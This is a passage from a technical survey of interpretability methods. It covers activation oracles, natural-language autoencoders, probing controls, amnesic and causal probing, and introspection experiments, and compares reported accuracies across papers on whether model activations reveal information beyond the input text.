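*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts a vector into a copy of the model without further training, while LIT trains the copy to answer questions. On a benchmark of facts such as a country's currency, with Llama 3.1 8B, LIT was right 64% of the time and Patchscopes 38%. An ordinary copy of Llama that received the text instead of the activations also scored 64%. When a separate network reconstructed the text from the activations and Llama answered from the reconstruction,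 it scored 82% on currencies, compared with 79% for LIT. LIT may still have used information beyond the text, but this benchmark can't show whether it did.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the target model on facts about fictional people and gave it prompts containing their names. When the facts matched the names, LIT got the country of origin right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, so that a name no longer suggested a country, LIT scored 3%. With invented names and invented facts, it scored zero on every question, although the target model had learned them.

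In the reverse experiment, the reader was taught the facts and the target was not. A faithful reader should then have nothing to report, but LIT gave the favourite food it had been taught 45% of the time and the country 12%. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would be right at least 10% of the time, which makes the result for countries weak evidence. The result for food suggests that LIT recovered the name from the activations and supplied the food from its own memory.

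Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test. They trained the oracle only on the original model, then applied it to a copy fine-tuned on facts about people. The prompt contained only a name, so the answer was in neither the text nor the oracle's memory. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference. This is evidence that oracles can read something beyond the text, but either they miss most of the facts or the activations don't contain them. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so their knowledge may have been fragile.

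In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda compared identical phrases that followed different text. They gave Qwen 3 32B 25 problems, each in a complete version and a version with necessary information removed. The model's reasoning sometimes contained the same neutral phrase in both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle received the activations for 54 such phrases and had to judge whether information was missing. In 53 of the 54 cases, it gave the same answer for both versions. This counts against the oracle as a practical tool, but it doesn't show whether the activations lacked the information or the oracle failed to read it.

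The same study ran an oracle without any activations. On topics that Qwen censors, such as Tiananmen Square, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, so its answers on those topics could not show what the activations contained. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends this no-activation check for all future evaluations.

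Oracles did better in some other tests. When Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" signal to the model's activations, the oracle detected it before a language model could find any change in the output. The oracle also predicted the preceding tokens better than a language model given only the text at the same positions, with an F1 score of 45% versus 19.5%.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of the poor results come from the scoring. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. In a test of whether the model was flattering the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, which is chance. But when cases were ranked by the probabilities it gave "Yes" and "No", a positive case ranked above a negative one 83% of the time. Scoring can't explain the whole disagreement, because Jakkli and colleagues used the same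 ranking measure in their flattery test and got only 60%.

Bauer and colleagues also changed the training questions to make text inversion less useful. A language model split a piece of written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer it from the first half's activations. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their new benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They describe the gain in capability as marginal, and training on narrow tasks never made the oracle outperform a simple linear probe.

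### Explanations that rebuild the vector

A description can get a good reconstruction score and still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must carry information about it.

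*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether the description also has to be true to score well. Both models normally train first on Claude's guesses about a text, but in this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Claude wrote false statements instead. After the usual training that followed, the descriptions accounted for 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% after a normal start. After the false start, 99.3% of the descriptions' claims were implausible, but only 7.6% were plausible after the normal start.

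One likely reason is that the false descriptions still quoted the last token correctly. A version trained only on the part of the description about that token accounted for 67% of the variation. The models were small and had little training data. Anthropic's larger version made plausible claims about a text's theme 64% of the time, but its reconstructions were slightly worse, at 61%.

These autoencoders can also sometimes recover information absent from the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them to models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The reader could have recovered only the hints and guessed the word from them, so the appropriate baseline is a language model that receives the same hints as text.

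### When a reader misses what is there

A reader's design can prevent it from using information, as in the XOR example, and its score also depends on which activations it receives. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with those of the last 50 tokens. The second score beat that of an ordinary Qwen given the full text, so testing the oracle on the last token alone would have been misleading.

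Too little training can also lower the score. Optimisation can fail less visibly too, especially for word-by-word readers. Such a reader can lower its loss quickly by learning grammar and using the earlier tokens, and the remaining errors may provide little training signal for learning how the vector encodes information. The loss can then level off while the reader barely uses the vector.

Even a reader that extracts the information may not output it. *When activation oracles learn not to read* (2026) describes oracles trained on the activations of models that hide a secret word. These oracles became worse at naming that word but could still name other models' secret words. An oracle trained on the original model could recover the word from the same activations, and a linear probe could find it inside the failing oracle. The loss occurred in the failing oracle's later layers. Undoing the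 fine-tuning in its middle layers partly restored the answer.

Bauer and colleagues suggest catching false answers by asking an oracle the same question repeatedly and checking whether its answers agree. On a secret-word test, 46.6% of an oracle's single answers were right. When at least eight of ten repeated answers agreed, 94.3% were right, though only 19.4% of cases met that standard. Checking for agreement helps to filter out random guesses, but the failing oracles were usually confident, and an oracle that consistently avoids a word would also give answers that agree.

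### Controls for each kind of error

No single control covers both directions of error, so a careful study needs several.

| Control | Error it detects |
|---|---|
| The same reader, trained with an empty input | The representation gets credit for the reader's knowledge or the earlier words |
| Representations shuffled between examples | Answers look right but don't depend on this text's representation |
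| An untrained encoder of the same design | The encoder's training gets credit for what random weights also preserve |
| A word-count vector | A score that reflects only topic and vocabulary passes for something richer |
| A representation of known content | The representation gets the blame for a reader that can't read it |
| Readers of several sizes | One reader's limit passes for the representation's limit |
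| Repeated runs with different random seeds | A lucky or unlucky training run passes for a real difference |

Shuffled vectors can show that a reader uses the representation, but they can't replace the empty input when calculating a gain. In the four-word example, the cautious reader has a loss of 1.32 bits with the right vector and 2 bits with none, so the gain is 0.68 bits. A vector from another text indicates the wrong pair half the time, which raises the average loss to 2.32 bits, 1 bit more than with the right vector. For a bolder reader that puts 98% of its probability on the indicated pair, the difference between shuffled and right vectors would be 2.8 bits, even though the vector contains only 1 bit. This problem disappears if the researcher also trains the reader on shuffled vectors, because it then learns to ignore them.

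For the control with known content, the researcher can use vectors from an autoencoder that is known to reproduce the text, as Badger did, or build vectors that list the tokens directly. Either kind should have about the same length and scale as the vectors under study. If the reader fails on the control vectors, its failure on the vectors under study is little evidence that the information is missing. If it succeeds on them, that doesn't prove it can read every other format.

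Each size of reader needs its own empty-input baseline, because a larger language model also predicts better without the vector. If the gain over that baseline keeps growing with reader size, even the largest reader probably hasn't extracted all the information in the vector. If the gain levels off, the readers may have extracted all of it, or they may share the same weakness.

Repeated runs have to include the baseline and retrain the reader each time. Testing one trained reader on more examples makes its score more precise but doesn't show how much the score depends on the random starting weights. The significance tests in Li's study have this limitation. Bauer and colleagues trained their main versions with three seeds, and the ranking of their training methods stayed the same.

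Readers that answer in words need two more checks. One uses facts that only the target model has learned, as in the test with fictional people. The other uses the same text after different contexts, as in the test with missing information. An empty input shows how much an oracle can answer from memory, but it doesn't detect text inversion, because without activations there is no text to recover.

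## Does the model use what the reader finds?

A reader can pass every control and still find something the network ignores. Suppose a network predicts whether the next word is north, south, east or west, and its encoder produces a vector of four bits. The first shows whether the word is in the pair north/south or east/west. The second shows whether the text is in the past tense. The third is an unrelated bit m, and the fourth is m XOR c, where c picks out the word within its pair.

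The later layers multiply the second number by zero, so the tense of the text never affects the prediction, even though a linear probe can read the tense perfectly. The network computes c from the last two numbers and uses it in every prediction, but a linear probe for c has a gain of zero because c is the XOR of those numbers, which no weighted sum can recover.

### Storing what the task doesn't need

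Networks do store properties that didn't help with the task they were trained on. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of encoders on only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help to choose between the three answers. For comparison, they trained a second set of encoders on the same number of ordinary pairs.

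A probe with 200 hidden units then predicted tense from each encoder's vectors. The words that signalled tense in its training sentences did not recur in its test sentences, so it couldn't succeed by memorising them. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. These are the results for an LSTM that processes the sentence in both directions and averages its states:

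| Property | Probe accuracy, ordinary training | Probe accuracy, property never varied in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. Across four encoder designs, the largest fall was 2.6 points.

Much of this information came from the word vectors, which were trained before the experiment. With random starting vectors and the full training set, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random starting vectors, encoders whose training pairs never varied in tense did about as well as the comparison encoders. In an artificial task, the encoder only had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted "c" at random into half of the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance. Detection was worse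 when the encoder's vectors were smaller, so encoders may store useless information partly because they have spare capacity.

These experiments show that a property can be readable without being useful for the training task. The trained network might still respond to such a property by accident, and finding out whether it does requires testing the network itself.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding proposes three conditions for a network's vectors to represent a property, in the sense philosophers of cognitive science use. The vectors must carry information about the property. The network must use that information to perform its task. And a vector must be able to misrepresent the property, which means it can be wrong about a particular text. Harding treats these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition.

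A reader's score bears only on information. To test use, Harding requires a change to the vector that makes the property less certain and leaves everything else alone. Write h for the original vector, h′ for the altered one and g for a probe. For the property Z under test, the probe's prediction must become more uncertain:

H(g_Z(h′)) > H(g_Z(h))

For every other property Y, it must stay almost the same:

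KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(h′)) ≈ 0

If the network's output then gets worse, the network uses the information on that text. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the property, so the probes stand in for them, and both conditions must hold for every successful probe that plausibly resembles those layers. For example, if the later layers are linear, only linear probes count. Harding leaves open which probes qualify in general.

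Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical error. BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the vector until the probes label the word a noun, without changing their other predictions. If BERT then gives a higher probability to "grammatical", the explanation holds. Finding that a probe labels "waltzes" a verb wouldn't be enough, because the probe might have misclassified the word.

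Some causal analyses also show only what information a representation contains. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, studied a language model trained on programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text contained the first and last positions but not the ones in between. They compared a probe for the true intermediate positions with a probe for the positions that the same programs would produce under altered rules. If the altered positions are at least as easy for a probe to learn, higher accuracy on the true ones must come partly from what the model learned. The comparison doesn't test whether the model uses those positions to choose its next token.

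### Removing a property from BERT

A test of use has four steps:

1. Run the network on a text up to the chosen layer.
2. Remove the property from the vector there, or change its value.
3. Run the remaining layers on the altered vector.
4. Compare the output with the original output, and with the output after an unrelated change of similar size.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this test to BERT's word predictions. They removed each property with a method called iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear probe, deletes the directions that the probe relies on and trains another probe on what remains. For a single direction w of length 1, the deletion is

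h′ = h − (w · h) w

If w is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then w · h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The probe's weighted sum is now 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. It would be 0 for any other starting vector too, so the probe can no longer distinguish between texts. The process stops when a new probe's accuracy is at most one percentage point higher than that of always guessing the most common label.

Elazar and colleagues altered the last layer's vectors, which have 768 numbers. BERT originally predicted 94% of the words correctly.

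| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
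| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that its output depends on that information. Phrase boundaries were easy to read from the representation, but removing them did not hurt accuracy. Removing grammatical relations cut accuracy to 7.1%, but this is much weaker evidence than the size of the drop suggests, because removing a similar number of random directions also destroyed nearly all of BERT's accuracy.

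BERT scored 94% in these tests because it could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, BERT scored about 57% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to infer a word from its context. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech labels in the masked test lowered accuracy from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. After this removal, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a".

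A model may use a property in earlier layers even if the last layer doesn't need it. Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers of BERT and ran the remaining layers. With masked words, removing information about phrase boundaries had the largest effect in the middle layers. A finding that a property is unused therefore applies only to the layer tested.

Probe accuracy didn't predict how much harm removing a property did, although six properties are too few to rule out a relationship. A later paper, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks vectors into many rarely active features, to find the features that a probe for true and false statements relies on. Removing features chosen partly by how they activate flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the features most closely aligned with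 the probe.

Small networks trained on brackets also contain readable information that they apparently don't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested, even in sequences unlike the training data. Removing the directions those probes used had almost no effect on the networks' behaviour.

### Removing too much or too little

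The main objection to these tests is that an intervention rarely removes all of the property and nothing else. The network may go on using whatever is left of the property, which makes the property look unimportant. If the intervention also removes other information, the output may get worse for a reason unrelated to the property.

Nullspace projection can remove too little because it deletes only information a linear probe can find. In the opening example, it would find no direction for c and leave the vector unchanged. BERT's later layers also recovered much of what the method had deleted. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

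The check for removing too much was to give the deleted label back as an extra input and retrain the output layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information. This check is lenient, because adding the labels and retraining improved even the undamaged model by 3 or 4 points.

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, explain why a probe is a poor test of whether a removal is complete. In their example, one number in the vector encodes whether the next verb is singular or plural, and another encodes which verb it is. In the text, "walk" is always plural and "go" is always singular. If a researcher removes the first number, a probe can still use the second to recover the full 0.88 bits of information about whether the verb is singular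 or plural. To make every probe fail, the researcher would have to delete the verb's identity too.

Guerner and colleagues avoid this problem by combining the singular-or-plural component of one context with the remaining components of another, so that the two no longer go together. They also measure the information through the language model's own word probabilities instead of a probe. Four scores, each ideally 1, describe the result:

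| Score | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | How much information about the property disappears when its component does | 0.64 |
| Encapsulation | How much of that information the component holds by itself | 0.50 |
| Stability | How much other information survives the removal | 0.83 |
| Containment | How free the component is of other information | 0.77 |

The averages cover grammatical properties and opinions in restaurant reviews. They come from a single direction per property, found with LEACE, a widely used removal method. By this standard, LEACE removes both too little and too much.

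Changing the property's value can work better than deleting it. Guerner and colleagues replaced the singular-or-plural component with one from contexts that called for the other verb form. GPT-2 and Llama 2 then preferred the form that matched the replacement almost as often as they had originally preferred the correct one. The method failed for grammatical gender in a French model. The successful results are also limited because the replacement creates vectors that the model might never produce from real text.

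*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared the leading methods and found that all of them face a tradeoff between removing a property completely and leaving other properties undamaged. Methods that change a property's value were more complete and more reliable than methods that delete it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a more powerful intervention isn't always better, because it may also do more collateral damage.

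Elazar and colleagues left open how to compare the importance of different properties. Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, propose dividing the entropy of the labels by the entropy of the text:

ρ = H(labels) / H(text)

Nikoulina and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, removing a property raises the model's loss at least roughly in proportion to ρ, the share of the sentence's information that the property's labels contain, and their experiments agree. However, the proof requires ρ to be greater than 1 − σ, where σ is the vector's information about its own word divided by the entropy of the whole sentence. If the sentence has 100 bits of entropy and the vector has 10 bits about its word, the labels must contain over 90% of the information in the sentence. Parts of speech contain far less, so only the experiments support the result for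 ordinary labels. In the tests with nullspace projection, the researchers also retrained the output layer after each removal. The rise in loss therefore shows how much word prediction depends on the property, which may differ from how much the original output layer used it.

### Can the model report what a probe can read?

Another approach is to ask the model a question and compare its answer with a probe's. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) does this with OLMo 3 32B, an open language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Introspection here means a model's ability to report on its own internal states.

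The researchers gave the model nine numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." They added the same vector to the model's activations at every word of one sentence, without changing the text. They then asked the model which sentence had been altered, and took the most probable digit from 1 to 9 as its answer. A linear probe predicted the altered sentence from the activations at the position where the model answers. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

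| Training stage | Where the vector was added | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | Layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | Layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | Layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

In all three cases, the added vector was four times as long as a typical activation, and the probe used layer 24 of 64. Rubin and colleagues chose the layer-0 setting after seeing the results of a wider search, because it gave the released model its best answers.

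The gap at 8.4 billion tokens shows that the location of the change had reached the answer position in a form that weighted sums could recover, so the wrong answers were not due to missing information. But the gap doesn't show that the model identified the altered sentence and failed to report it. Each probe learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model received none and also had to interpret the question. The model had completed less than 1% of its pretraining and may have been unable to answer any question of this kind. Asking it about the visible words in the same format would help separate these explanations.

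The gap nearly closed by the end of training, but this doesn't show that the model had begun to use the features the probe reads. Its answer may depend on other features that also reveal the location, as Rubin and colleagues point out. In a related experiment, they blocked attention from the altered sentence to later positions, and the trace there disappeared. This shows that the signal travels through attention, but not which part of it determines the answer. To test whether the model uses the features the probe reads, one could remove the probe's directions at the answer position and ask the question again.

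An accurate answer also doesn't imply a general ability to inspect internal computation, because the trace of the altered sentence is easy to find. Before any training, the probe identified the sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled its labels. In other networks with random weights and a stronger added vector, a probe was right 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% 256 tokens later.

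*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) makes a similar comparison for questions about which of two things causes the other. It reports that models can encode the direction of causation even when their yes-or-no answers don't express it.

### Four combinations of results

The four-number vector from the beginning of the section illustrates three of the four combinations. A property that the encoder discards, such as whether the text contains a question, would illustrate the fourth. Researchers can test whether the model uses a property without relying on a probe by replacing the vector with one from a text that differs only in that property and counting how often the predicted word changes.

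| Property | Linear probe's gain | Predictions that change | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pair the word is in | 1 bit | 100% | Readable and used |
| Past tense | 1 bit | 0% | Readable and unused |
| Which word within the pair (c) | 0 bits | 100% | Used, but unreadable for a linear probe |
| Contains a question | 0 bits | 0% | Neither readable for a linear probe nor used |

In a real network, each conclusion needs a qualification. Concluding that a property is readable and used requires evidence that the intervention did not change other properties. Concluding that it is readable but unused applies only to the layer and task tested, because the network may have used the property earlier or have a second copy elsewhere. If a property is used but unreadable, the information must still be in the vector, so the next step is to try a stronger reader.

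When the reader can't find a property and the model doesn't use it, the information may be missing from the representation, or it may be there in a form the reader can't extract. In the example it is certainly missing, because texts that differ only in whether they contain a question have identical vectors.
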